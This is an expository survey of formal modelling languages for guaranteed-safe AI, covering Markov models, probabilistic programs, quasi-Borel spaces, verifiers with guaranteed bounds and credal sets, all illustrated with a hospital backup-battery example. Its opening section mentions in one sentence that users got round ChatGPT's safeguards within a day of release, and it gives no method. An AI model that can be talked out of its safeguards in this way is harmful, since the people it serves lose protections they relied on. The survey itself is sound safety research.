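# Formal languages for world models and safety specifications in guaranteed-safe AI

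## What a modelling language has to do in guaranteed-safe AI

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. A guarantee can be either a proof that the system will stay within a stated limit or a reliable upper bound on the probability that it will not. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) defined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and argued for it over the usual practice of testing. Testing can reveal failures, but it can't establish how a system will behave on untested inputs. They point out that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

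Three components produce the guarantee. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* is a formal statement of which effects in the world model are acceptable. A *verifier* is a procedure that establishes that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and they would like the acceptable level of risk to be set by collective deliberation. As long as the verifier can establish that the system meets the specification, it doesn't matter how developers built the system or whether anyone understands its inner workings.

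Two of these components, the world model and the safety specification, have to be written in a formal notation. A person or program has to describe a hospital or a power grid, for example, in a notation exact enough for proofs, and then state in a matching notation what is allowed to happen there. The notation limits what they can describe and later prove.

### Why harm needs a model of outcomes

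A specification could in principle refer only to the AI system's inputs and outputs, not to the world. Some useful properties have this form, such as adversarial robustness. For example, altering a few pixels in an image should not change how the system classifies it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis behind a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple (2024) accepts that such properties are worth having but denies that they include any physical kind of safety.

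Harm happens outside the system, and the same output can be harmless or dangerous depending on conditions there. An instruction to draw extra power from a hospital's backup battery does no damage while the grid is up, but it might in the third hour of a power cut. A specification that refers only to the controller's inputs and outputs could forbid the instruction whenever the meter shows a cut. Whether that rule is too lax or too strict depends on how long cuts last, which is a fact about the grid that the controller's inputs and outputs don't include.

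Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a harder case, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so the world model would have to be very detailed. The specification could instead require only that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a black box.

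### A hospital battery

Suppose a hospital has a 10 kWh backup battery and draws 2 kWh each hour during a power cut. At the end of each hour, the supply returns with probability 1/2. A cut that lasts five hours empties the battery, even if the supply returns at the end of the fifth hour. The battery therefore empties if the supply fails to return at the end of each of the first four hours, which has probability 0.5^4 = 0.0625. The safety specification allows a probability of at most 0.1 that the battery empties during a cut, so the hospital is within its limit.

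A *state* is everything the model records about the system at one moment, here the charge and whether the supply is on. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states that forms one possible history. For example, a cut that ends after two hours has the trajectory "10 kWh and off, 8 kWh and off, 6 kWh and on", with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The model is a *Markov chain*, which means that the probability of each next state is fixed and depends only on the present state. *Evaluation of A Resilience Embedded System Using Probabilistic Model-Checking* (2014) gives the usual definition, a system of states and transitions with a probability on each transition. The condition on the next state constrains what the modeller puts into a state. "Supply off" would not be enough on its own, because the risk of running out of charge depends on how long the cut has already lasted. If the state also includes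 the charge, the modeller can ignore what happened earlier.

Suppose we add an AI controller to this chain, and in any hour it may decide to charge the hospital's electric ambulance, which takes a further 2 kWh. A Markov chain in which a controller or an opponent also makes choices is called a *Markov decision process*. If we fix the controller's rule for choosing, called its *policy*, the choices disappear and every outcome has a definite probability again.

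| Hour of the cut | Probability that the cut reaches this hour | Charge at the end of the hour | Charge if the ambulance charges in hour 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 kWh | 6 kWh |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 kWh | 4 kWh |
| 3 | 0.25 | 4 kWh | 2 kWh |
| 4 | 0.125 | 2 kWh | 0 kWh |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0 kWh | – |

If the controller charges the ambulance for one hour, in any of the first four hours of a cut, the battery runs out in the fourth hour instead of the fifth and the probability doubles to 0.125. A verifier using this model would accept a policy of never charging the ambulance during a cut and reject a policy of charging it once.

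Engineers have long used models of this kind, and *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) reviews 25 years of this work. The choices in a decision process represent an attacker's moves in security work, the order in which machines act in network protocols, and the robot's own policy in robotics. Safety standards for critical equipment often set an acceptable probability or rate of failure, much like the battery's 0.1, and engineers have used probabilistic model checking to check two competing airbag designs against such standards.

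These models include two kinds of uncertainty. Some events have a probability, such as the 1/2 for the return of the supply. For others, the model only lists the possibilities, which is called Knightian uncertainty.

Dalrymple and colleagues fit both into one formal definition. Let S be the set of states, A the set of actions open to the AI system and O the set of observations it can make. A policy π takes the record of past observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model is a function

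m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)),

where Δ stands for "probability distributions over" and P for "sets of". Given a state and an action, then, m returns a set of distributions over what the AI system observes and which state comes next. If the set always has exactly one member, every probability is known. A larger set, such as a credal set (a convex set of distributions, any of which may be the right one), adds Knightian uncertainty. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The AI system qualifies if the answer lies in a permissible set. For the battery, ψ(π, m) is the probability that the battery empties, and the permissible set runs from 0 to 0.1.

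All of this assumes that the model m is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to account for doubt about that. If the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, it stays correct for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.01 and five hourly steps, that is about 0.951. Anything might happen in the remaining 0.049, so the upper bound on the probability of an empty battery rises from 0.0625 to about 0.11, and the hospital can no longer show that it meets the specification.

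Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complicated for any adequate model. The first, which seems right, is that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The second is that AI systems able to carry out complicated plans reliably, which they consider the ones to worry about, could exist only in a world that accurate models can capture. The second reply does not fully answer the objection, because a neural network may predict the world very well in a form that nobody can read. Its success would not show that anyone can write an accurate model in a language fit for proof and inspection.

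### The language and what people write in it

One could write the battery model as a table, a diagram or a program. Any of those languages could also express a false model in which the battery stores 100 kWh. That mistake is in the model, and its author can correct it. But if the language cannot express that a probability is unknown, every model written in it has that limitation.

Harel and Rumpe (2004), in *Meaningful Modeling*, divide the definition of a language into three parts. The *syntax* is the set of permitted expressions. The *semantic domain* is the collection of mathematical objects those expressions can stand for, and the *semantic mapping* M takes each expression to its object. (People often say just "semantics" for the domain and the mapping together.) For arithmetic, one clause of the mapping is

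M("a + b") = M(a) + M(b),

where the first plus sign is a mark on paper and the second is the operation of addition. This looks like pedantry until the language contains a symbol with no customary meaning. Harel and Rumpe include a function called "foo" and stipulate that M("foo(a)") = M(a) × M(a), which no reader could have guessed.

The problems caused by undefined semantics usually arise with diagrams. Harel and Rumpe draw boxes joined by arrows that compute n(n + 1)/2 from an input n, and they count more than twelve reasonable semantic domains for drawings of this type. The drawing doesn't show, for example, whether the boxes have memory, or whether messages queue on the arrows or get lost. Until someone specifies these details, two engineers can agree on the drawing but disagree about the system, and a verifier has no definite object to prove anything about.

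PRISM is a widely used tool for checking probabilistic models. A PRISM program declares variables and gives rules for updating them. *QANAD* (2024) explains that a state is one assignment of values to all the variables, and that the program stands for a Markov chain or a Markov decision process. The battery needs two variables, a whole-number charge from 0 to 10 and a supply that is on or off, which makes 22 possible states. PRISM needs only the states that the system can reach from its starting point, as *Improving Probabilistic Bisimulation for MDPs Using Machine Learning* (2023) notes. There are 11 of these if the battery starts full with the supply off and the model stops when the supply returns. The program text is the syntax and the chain of 11 states is its meaning, so any proof is about the chain.

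### Five demands

A language for this work must first be able to *express the system*. Hourly steps suit the battery only because the example is crude. A real battery drains continuously, the supply can return at any minute, and the probability that it will may well be unknown. The model must also include the controller, which may be a neural network. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists as a research goal verifiable models of how AI systems affect their environment, and describes them as still challenging to construct.

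It must also let people *combine parts*. Different people understand the battery, the grid and the wards, and each group will want to write its own model. Harel and Rumpe call a semantics compositional when the meaning of the whole follows from the meanings of the parts, which they consider highly desirable, often difficult and sometimes impossible. *Development Use Cases for Semantics-Driven Modeling Languages* adds the requirement that refining the description of one component should automatically refine the whole. Otherwise, improving the battery model could force engineers to redo every proof about the hospital.

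Models in the language must *admit proof*. For the battery, we can calculate the probability of emptying by working backwards from 2 kWh. With 2 kWh left and the supply off, the battery is certain to empty. With 4 kWh the probability is 1/2, since the supply may return first. It is 1/4 with 6 kWh, 1/8 with 8 kWh, and 1/16, or 0.0625, with the full 10 kWh. This short calculation covers every trajectory, including any that a tester would not have thought to simulate.

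Auditors must be able to read the model and the specification. They don't need to read the proof, because a small trusted program can check a proof certificate, but no program can check that the model resembles the hospital or that the specification says what its staff want. For example, the specification might leave unclear whether the limit of 0.1 applies to each power cut or to each year. The battery passes if the limit applies to each cut. With two cuts a year, however, the chance that it empties at least once is 1 − 0.9375², about 0.12, so it fails if the limit applies to each year. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which deals with AI agents in the physical world, warns that writing a correct specification is error-prone. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) points out that if a user misunderstands a property, the software will apply it anyway.

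Finally, *machines must be able to write* in the language, because a team of experts could not write a model of a whole hospital and its grid by hand in reasonable time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that large language models could write much of it, but results so far are mixed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas and Nowroozi, 2026) reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language-model translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The review covers work from 2022 to May 2026, so these figures may well understate what the newest models can do. The kind of error matters more than the error rate. Suppose a machine translation has the supply returning with probability 1/2 every *half*-hour. The program is legal, but the computed probability of an empty battery falls to 0.5^9, about 0.002. The verifier now accepts ambulance charging as well,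 with a proof that is valid for the model but not for the real hospital.

### Where the demands collide

The oldest of these conflicts is between expressiveness and ease of proof. Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, argued that correct reasoning becomes dramatically harder as a language becomes more expressive. *Development Use Cases for Semantics-Driven Modeling Languages* adds that when designers choose which analysis techniques a language should support, they restrict what it can model. If the battery's charge varies continuously, for example, there are infinitely many states. A proof that checks them one at a time would never finish, so another method is needed.

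Combining components also makes proof harder. Ten components with 11 states each can have up to 11^10 joint states, about 26 billion. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol that handled models of more than 10^10 states, but they attribute success on such models partly to their regularity. A hospital's equipment is likely to be less regular than a protocol.

One option is to put less detail in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract set of states can make verification easier but the model less accurate. For people, whose behaviour no readable model will predict well, they recommend nondeterminism, which means that the model leaves the choice open without giving probabilities and the proof must cover every option. This keeps the model short and legible, but a rare choice can then make the proof fail. Suppose that hospital staff can plug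 in the ambulance by hand, for at most an hour in any cut. If the model leaves that choice open, the worst-case probability is 0.125 and the verifier cannot establish the specification, even if staff would do it in only one cut out of a thousand. If the model includes the one-in-a-thousand figure, the probability barely changes from 0.0625, but somebody has to defend that figure to an auditor.

Auditing gets harder as machines write more. In *Safeguarded AI*, the ARIA programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann expects that as proof search scales up, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to examine carefully. Precision does not make them easier to examine. *STL* (2023) tested people on specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. It concluded that such specifications are not inherently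 human-interpretable and that experts in formal methods overestimate how readable they are. English is far easier to read, and AI systems write it fluently, but it has no fixed mapping from sentences to meanings. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore place natural-language specifications interpreted by a black-box AI system near the bottom of their scale of safety.

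## Probabilistic programs as world models

A probabilistic program is a computer program that makes random choices. It can take a different path each time it runs, so it describes a probability distribution over runs. PRISM's models are a simple case, in which every variable has finitely many values. General-purpose probabilistic languages add functions, unlimited loops and continuous quantities, and most also have a command that conditions the distribution on observed data.

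### From a program to a distribution

The hospital battery takes six lines:

```
charge := 10
supply := off
while supply = off and charge > 0:
    charge := charge - 2
    if flip(1/2): supply := on
return charge
```

The expression `flip(1/2)` is true with probability 1/2. Each pass through the loop represents one hour of the power cut, and the loop ends when the supply returns or the battery is empty.

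We can find the distribution by following all the probability through the program at once instead of a single run. At the start, all of it is on "10 kWh and off". The first pass takes the charge to 8 kWh, after which half the probability leaves the loop and half stays. The second pass takes the remaining half to 6 kWh, and a quarter of the total leaves. After four passes, 1/16 is still in the loop, with 2 kWh and the supply off. The fifth pass takes the charge to zero, which ends the loop whatever the last flip gives. The program therefore returns 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 kWh with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. The probability of 0 kWh matches the 0.0625 from the Markov chain.

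Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024), in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*, define the meaning of a program in this way, as a function from one distribution to another. Leaving observations aside, the function W for a loop with body B is the smallest solution of

W(μ) = μ_exit + W(B(μ_stay)),

where μ_exit is the part of the distribution μ that fails the loop's test and μ_stay is the part that passes it. It has to be the smallest solution because some loops never end. For a loop that does nothing forever, the equation reduces to W(μ) = W(μ), which any answer satisfies. The smallest solution gives every result probability zero, which is right, since the program never returns anything.

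Another way to define the meaning is to fix the results of all the random choices in advance, which leaves an ordinary program with only one run. Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022), in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, do this and call such a list of results a *trace*. For the battery, the trace "no, no, yes" has probability 1/8 and returns 4 kWh. Two traces return 0 kWh, one in which the supply comes back at the end of the fifth hour and one in which it doesn't. Each has probability 1/32, so the probability of returning 0 kWh is again 0.0625.

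### Conditioning on observations

Suppose the battery has an alarm that sounds when the charge falls to 4 kWh. The morning after a power cut, an engineer learns only that the alarm went off during the night. To find out how likely it is that the battery emptied, she adds `observe charge <= 4` before the last line of the program. This removes every run that contradicts the observation and rescales the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. The runs that end with 4, 2 or 0 kWh have total probability 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/4, so the probability of an empty battery rises to (1/16)/(1/4) = 1/4. Statisticians call the distribution before the observation the *prior* and the one after it the *posterior*. The hospital still meets its specification, because the limit of 0.1 applies to the prior probability of an empty battery.

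Conditioning is easy to get wrong without a program. Zaiser and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle by the mathematician Elchanan Mossel. You throw a die until you get a 6, and all the throws turn out to be even. What is the expected number of throws, including the 6? The answer is 1.5, but most people say 3, as if the die had only the faces 2, 4 and 6. A long series of throws has many chances to produce an odd number, so knowing that none appeared makes a short series more likely. In an online survey that Zaiser and colleagues cite, only 27% of participants chose the correct answer. The program for the puzzle has an `observe` line inside a loop and can't be interpreted the wrong way.

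Many observations are noisy measurements, which make some runs less plausible without ruling them out. The program then gives each run a *weight*. Beutner and colleagues illustrate this with a pedestrian who is lost on a long road, somewhere between 0 and 3 km from home. He walks a random distance of up to 1 km in a random direction, and repeats this until he reaches home. His step counter then shows 1.1 km, with a typical error of 0.1 km. Where did he start? In one possible run he starts 0.3 km from home, walks 0.2 km away from it and then 0.7 km towards it. That makes 0.9 km, two typical errors below the reading, so the run gets about a seventh of the weight of a run that covers exactly 1.1 km. In general, the posterior probability that the result lies in a set U is

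(1/Z) ∫ weight(s) ds, taken over the traces s whose result lies in U,

where Z is the same integral over all traces.

The rule cannot be applied directly to an observation with probability zero, because that would mean dividing by zero. This happens when a program observes the exact value of a continuous quantity, such as a voltage. Languages usually get around this by weighting runs, as above, or by conditioning on a small neighbourhood of the value and shrinking it. Saad (2026), in *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs*, shows that both techniques can give results that disagree with sound statistical reasoning. If a language gives the wrong meaning to an observation, even a correct verifier can prove a safety bound on the wrong probability. Saad constructs a semantics that yields an explicit Bayes rule for programs with loops, branches and mixed discrete and continuous quantities.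 However, no general algorithm can compute the posterior, even where it exists.

### Restricted and universal languages

The designers of a probabilistic language must decide how much a program may do. Dice is at the restricted end, since its programs make finitely many discrete choices and have only bounded loops. Such a program has finitely many runs, so an algorithm can in principle find its distribution exactly. Dice exploits the structure of the program to avoid listing the runs one by one, which would soon become infeasible. Beutner and colleagues note that it can handle programs with hundreds of thousands of random variables.

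The battery program fits in Dice, because the charge runs out after five passes. A program for the length of the power cut itself does not:

```
hours := 1
while not flip(1/2): hours := hours + 1
return hours
```

This loop ends with probability 1, but there is no limit on how long it might take. Stopping it after a fixed number of passes, such as ten, can change the answers. Beutner and colleagues found several benchmark programs for PSI, another exact tool, in which this had happened. In one of them, the resulting distribution had a spike at 10 that came from the cut-off, not from the system being modelled.

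*Universal* languages, such as Church, Anglican and Pyro, have no such limits. Their programs can call themselves, generate an unlimited number of random quantities, as the pedestrian's does, and compute anything that any other program can. As a result, exact methods mostly don't work on them, and no algorithm can always tell whether a program will finish.

Many universal languages also treat functions as values, so a program can take a function as input, return one or draw one at random. The battery program above describes a hospital with no AI controller. To add one, we could write `charge := charge - 2 - policy(charge)`, where `policy` is a function that returns 2 when the controller charges the ambulance and 0 otherwise. The world model then takes a policy as input and returns a distribution, so a verifier can use the same model for any controller. If the controller's designers used randomness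 to choose the policy, the model must also accept a *random* function.

### Random functions and quasi-Borel spaces

Standard probability theory does not handle random functions well. *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory* (Heunen, Kammar and colleagues, 2017) begins with a short program that fits a straight line to five data points. The program draws a slope and an intercept at random, builds the function f(x) = slope × x + intercept, conditions on the five points and returns f, so the result is a distribution over functions. Representing each line by its slope and intercept would avoid the problem here, but a general language must also give a meaning to programs whose random functions have no such short description.

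The difficulty is that standard probability theory assigns probabilities only to *measurable* sets. For the real numbers, these are usually the Borel sets, which are all the sets one can build from intervals by taking complements and countable unions. A function is measurable if, for every measurable set of outputs, the inputs that map into it form a measurable set. If f is measurable and x is random, then the probability that f(x) is negative, for example, is well defined.

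To do the same for random functions, we would have to choose which sets of functions count as measurable. The choice would have to make function application measurable, where application takes a function f and a number r and returns f(r). Robert Aumann proved that no such choice exists for the space of all measurable functions from real numbers to real numbers. So the standard theory has no general rule for what happens when a program draws a function and a number at random and applies the function to the number, although programs in these languages routinely do this.

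Heunen and colleagues repair this by starting from random variables instead of measurable sets. A *quasi-Borel space* is a set X together with a collection M of functions from the real numbers to X. The idea is that all randomness comes from one random real number u, and the functions in M are the permitted ways of turning u into an element of X. The collection has to satisfy three conditions:

- If α is in M and g is a measurable function from real numbers to real numbers, then the function u ↦ α(g(u)) is in M.
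- Every constant function is in M.
- If we cut the real line into countably many Borel pieces and use a different member of M on each piece, the combined function is in M.

A probability distribution on X is then a pair (α, μ), where α is in M and μ is an ordinary distribution for u.

For the battery, let u be uniform between 0 and 1, and let α(u) be 8 kWh if u is at least 1/2, 6 if it is between 1/4 and 1/2, 4 between 1/8 and 1/4, 2 between 1/16 and 1/8, and 0 below 1/16. Since α is constant on each of these five intervals, it is in M by the second and third conditions. The probability of an empty battery is the length of the last interval, 0.0625. The new theory agrees with the old one here, and Heunen and colleagues show the same for all the standard spaces, including the real numbers and countable sets.

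The theory's treatment of functions is new. A random function assigns a function α(u) to each u, and it is allowed if α(u)(x) depends in a well-behaved way on u and x together. Applying a random function to an argument then causes no trouble, because the definition already requires the result to be well behaved. The theory defines what a program means, but it doesn't provide a method for computing the probabilities.

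Researchers still use and extend quasi-Borel spaces. *Quasi-Measurable Spaces* (2021) generalises them by allowing sources of randomness other than the real numbers and dropping the third condition. *GradInf* (2026) uses quasi-Borel spaces to define a language for estimating gradients.

They were also the starting point for a project that ARIA funded in its Safeguarded AI programme. In 2024, Dalrymple listed programs in a purely functional probabilistic language among the kinds of world model that the programme's shared language should be able to represent, and gave large language models as an example of such programs. Ohad Kammar's team at the University of Edinburgh set out to design a core calculus on quasi-Borel spaces, a small formal language into which larger ones can be translated. According to ARIA's website, as quoted in *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025), the project would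 provide a syntax that supports type-checking and version control, and ways to embed other teams' formalisms in the calculus, or the calculus in theirs.

These are aims, and ARIA's page for Dalrymple's programme now lists the project as closed. Theoretical work with related funding has continued. *Mathematical foundations for symmetric programming and reasoning* (2026) acknowledges a Safeguarded AI grant called "Qbs4Safety", and QBS is the usual abbreviation for quasi-Borel spaces.

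### Estimates and guaranteed bounds

The simplest way to find the probability of an event from a program is the Monte Carlo method, which runs the program many times and counts how often the event occurs. It works for almost any program, but it gives only an estimate. Suppose the controller charges the ambulance for one hour in every power cut, so the true probability of an empty battery is 0.125, above the limit. If we simulate 100 cuts, there is a 28% chance that the battery empties in ten or fewer of them, which would lead us to conclude wrongly that the policy is within the limit. More runs make this error unlikely but cannot rule it out.

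Conditioning on observations makes the problem harder. We could run the program many times and discard every run that contradicts the observations, but if the observations are improbable, hardly any runs are left. Practical tools therefore use more sophisticated sampling methods. Their estimates approach the right answer in the long run, but there is usually no strong guarantee about the size of the error after any finite time.

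Beutner and colleagues applied two standard sampling methods, one in Anglican and one in Pyro, to the lost pedestrian problem and got two clearly different distributions for his starting point. Nothing in the output showed which was right. Their own tool, GuBPI, computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the true posterior. Pyro's answer fell outside these bounds, so it was wrong, while Anglican's fell within them. Zaiser and colleagues later traced the error to what seems to be an undocumented assumption in Pyro that every run makes the same number of random choices, which is not true of the pedestrian's walk.

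GuBPI works with intervals instead of single numbers. For example, it takes all starting distances between 0.3 and 0.6 km together and computes the range of results and weights they can lead to. For the lower bound, it counts only the boxes of traces whose results are certain to lie in the set of interest, each with its smallest possible weight. For the upper bound, it counts every box whose results might lie there, each with its largest possible weight. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds. For recursion beyond a set depth, GuBPI derives a cruder range that covers everything that could still happen.

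GuBPI took 84 minutes to compute the bounds for the pedestrian example, which is slow, but Pyro took about an hour to produce its wrong answer. A standard statistical check for faulty samplers ran for 32 hours without reaching a conclusion, and Beutner and colleagues estimated that a conclusive result would take more than 300 hours. On a two-dimensional mixture model, however, GuBPI took 4 hours and the statistical check took 1.5. The number of boxes also grows exponentially with the number of random quantities.

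A tool based on sound mathematics can still give wrong results. Beutner and colleagues compared GuBPI with an earlier tool that also computes bounds, and on some queries the two tools gave contradictory bounds. In one case, the earlier tool placed a probability between 0.5515 and 0.5632, while GuBPI placed it between 0.0003 and 0.0004. A simulation with a million samples gave a result consistent with GuBPI's bounds. This is a good reason to have verifiers for safety-critical systems produce evidence that a separate program can check.

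Zaiser and colleagues get much faster results by giving up continuous quantities. Their tool, Diabolo, handles programs whose variables are whole numbers from 0 upwards, with unlimited loops and `observe` commands. Its first method follows a loop for a fixed number of passes and then stops. It doesn't know where the probability still in the loop will end up, so it leaves that out of the lower bound and adds all of it to the upper bound. For the battery, the method gives these bounds on the probability of emptying:

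| Passes followed | Probability still in the loop | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

After four passes the upper bound is already below 0.1, so the specification holds, even though the method has not yet explored any run in which the battery empties. A safety proof often needs only one of the two bounds. With conditioning, the bounds start out looser because the probability of the observations is uncertain too. For Mossel's die, three unrollings of the loop give bounds of 0.5 and 1.25 on the probability of a single throw, which is actually 2/3. Further unrolling brings both bounds closer to that value.

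On three examples that both tools can handle, Diabolo's first method was between about 100 and 200,000 times faster than GuBPI. The die puzzle took Diabolo 0.0008 seconds and GuBPI 156 seconds. But the method cuts loops short and doesn't limit how large a variable might become in the unfinished runs, so it can't put an upper limit on an average, such as the expected length of a power cut.

The second method can, if it finds a distribution ν that is at least as large as the starting distribution everywhere and shrinks to at most c × ν after one pass, for some c below 1. At most c² × ν then remains after two passes, c³ × ν after three, and so on. The sum of this series bounds everything that can ever leave the loop. Diabolo searches for a suitable ν automatically by solving polynomial inequalities. For a simple counter that stops with probability 1/2 at each pass, it bounded the average, which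 is exactly 1, between 0.9999 and 1.006 in 0.12 seconds.

Zaiser and colleagues tried the second method on 43 programs with loops, and it found a bound for 37 of them, each within three seconds. For five of the others, no bound of this kind exists, and the method ran out of time on the last one. The 86% success rate applies only to programs that the language can express. The researchers excluded 15 candidates that relied on continuous quantities and another 12 for features such as negative numbers. Some of the bounds are also too wide to be useful. For a random walk in three dimensions, the tool could only place an average between about 9.4 and 685,000.

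Both tools analyse the value that a program returns at the end, but safety specifications usually concern the whole run, for example that the charge never falls below a certain level. *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) extends guaranteed bounds to such properties. The paper's tool bounds the probability that a run has one property over time, given that it has another. In principle, it could bound the probability that the hospital keeps at least 2 kWh throughout a cut, given that the alarm sounds at some point. The method also covers programs that may never finish, so it suits a controller that is supposed to keep running.

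### Scenic and the taxiing aircraft

The benchmarks above are small, and few of them involve an AI system. In some fields, engineers can write an adequate world model by hand because they know or control the environment. Dalrymple and colleagues give aircraft controllers as an example. Fremont and colleagues (2020) studied one, an experimental system from Boeing, in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI*. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's position relative to the runway centreline, and a controller uses the estimate to steer.

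The researchers described the possible situations in Scenic, a probabilistic language for scenes that a camera or other sensor might encounter. A Scenic program specifies where objects may be and how conditions such as weather and time of day may vary. It can also impose requirements, which work like `observe` and exclude scenes that break them. The researchers used each random scene to start a run in the flight simulator X-Plane. The toolkit VerifAI checked whether the aircraft stayed close enough to the centreline and looked for conditions in which it did not, a search known as *falsification*.

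It found many failures, including runs in which the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. The researchers then compared the failed runs, sorted them into distinct types and ran tests to confirm the causes. They used what they had learned to retrain the neural network, which eliminated several of the failure types and improved the system's overall performance.

The study relied on testing and did not prove a bound on the probability that the retrained system leaves the runway. Random tests can give a statistical guarantee. For example, if 3,000 independent runs produced no failures, we could be 95% confident that the probability of failure is below about 0.001. This would hold in reality only if conditions occur as often there as in the Scenic program and the simulator is accurate.

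A tool like GuBPI could not produce a proof from the Scenic program alone. The program is short and has a precise meaning, but it describes only the starting conditions. The rest of each run depends on a flight simulator that draws pictures of the runway and a neural network that interprets them. A proof would need a mathematical model of both. The study shows that a readable probabilistic program can be useful for finding faults even when much of the world model lies outside it.

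### The case for programs, and the case against

Dalrymple and colleagues call probabilistic programs a promising formalism for world models. A program is modular, so one engineer can improve the function that describes the battery without touching the one that describes the wards. Programmers can also read it, and language models can write programs because they were trained on so many. People can also build a program up as data arrive. Dalrymple and colleagues describe methods that keep many candidate programs at once and give more weight to those that predicted the latest observations well.

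I think the most often underrated advantage of a program is that it can be run. In the mistranslated battery model, the power supply has a 1/2 chance of returning every half-hour. An auditor might well miss this error when reading the program. But if she uses it to simulate power cuts, they last one hour on average instead of two, and anyone who has worked at the hospital for a few years could tell her that this is too short.

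Someone who understands each line of a program may still not know what distribution it represents. Mossel's puzzle, for example, fits in a few lines that any programmer can follow, yet most people get the answer wrong. Auditors would therefore need to examine a program's consequences as well as its text.

A more serious objection is that inference can require too much computation. The number of paths through a program can double with every `if`, and a model of a real hospital would contain thousands of them. Restricted languages such as Dice scale much better than universal ones, and the battery example shows that a rough upper bound may be enough. A team could write most of its model in a restricted language and use universal features only in the few parts that need them. But none of the results above comes close to a guarantee for a whole hospital, and GuBPI and Diabolo both scale poorly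 with the number of random quantities.

The other main objection is that a program in most of these languages represents one exact distribution. Whoever writes `flip(1/2)` claims that the probability is exactly 1/2. The usual reply is to make the unknown probability random too. If we draw p, the hourly probability that power returns, uniformly between 0 and 1 at the start of each cut, the probability that the battery empties becomes the average of (1 − p)⁴ over all p, which is 0.2. The hospital now fails its specification. But a uniform distribution is also an exact assumption, and nobody at the hospital has evidence for it either.

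A better approach is to let the program leave some choices open. *noDice* (2026) adds this nondeterminism to Dice, and its algorithm finds the highest probability of a result over every way of making those choices. For the hospital whose staff may plug in the ambulance by hand, it would return the worst-case probability, 0.125. The prototype can handle large programs, but so far only ones with bounded loops. It outputs the worst-case probability but not a program that shows which choices produce it.

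## Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves

A choice in noDice either has an exact probability or is left open. Hospitals usually know something in between, such as a range. Suppose the engineers accept that the supply returns with some probability r each hour, but can only justify a range of 0.4 to 0.6 for r. The battery empties if the supply fails to return four times in a row, which has probability (1 − r)⁴. That is 0.0256 if r = 0.6 and 0.1296 if r = 0.4. The specification allows at most 0.1, so a hospital that passed at r = 0.5 can no longer show that it passes.

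It hasn't clearly failed either, since any r above about 0.438 keeps the probability within the limit. If we made r random again, but uniform between 0.4 and 0.6, the average would be about 0.068 and the hospital would pass, but nobody has evidence for that distribution either. If r is actually 0.4, the battery will run out in 13% of power cuts, whatever the average was.

### Credal sets

The alternative is to keep the whole set of possibilities. A *credal set* is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that it contains every mixture of its members, and closed means that it includes its own boundary. The *lower probability* of an event E is the smallest probability that any member gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest:

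P_low(E) = min P(E) and P_up(E) = max P(E), over all P in the set.

The lower and upper probabilities of an empty battery are 0.0256 and 0.1296. Adding mixtures to the set doesn't change them, because a mixture of two distributions gives every event a probability between the two original ones. A safety proof needs only the upper probability of harm.

*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) introduces credal sets with an urn devised by Daniel Ellsberg. It holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are green or blue in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on green or blue. No single distribution justifies this preference, because green and blue would each need a probability below red's 1/3, but their probabilities must add up to 2/3. In the credal set, the probabilities of green and blue each range from 0 to 2/3, so someone who wants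 a guaranteed chance of winning has good reason to choose red.

Observations work as before, except that Bayes' rule applies to each member separately. If the engineer learns that the battery's alarm went off, the probability that the battery emptied becomes (1 − r)², so it lies between 0.16 and 0.36. It was 1/4 when r was 0.5.

Using a credal set still requires an assumption, usually that the true distribution lies somewhere inside the set (*Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, 2026). If r is really 0.3, a proof for the range from 0.4 to 0.6 does not apply to this hospital.

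### Markov models with intervals

An *interval Markov chain* gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value. Adding a controller's choices gives an interval Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes such models as a game in which the controller picks actions and an imaginary opponent called *nature* picks the probabilities from the permitted ranges.

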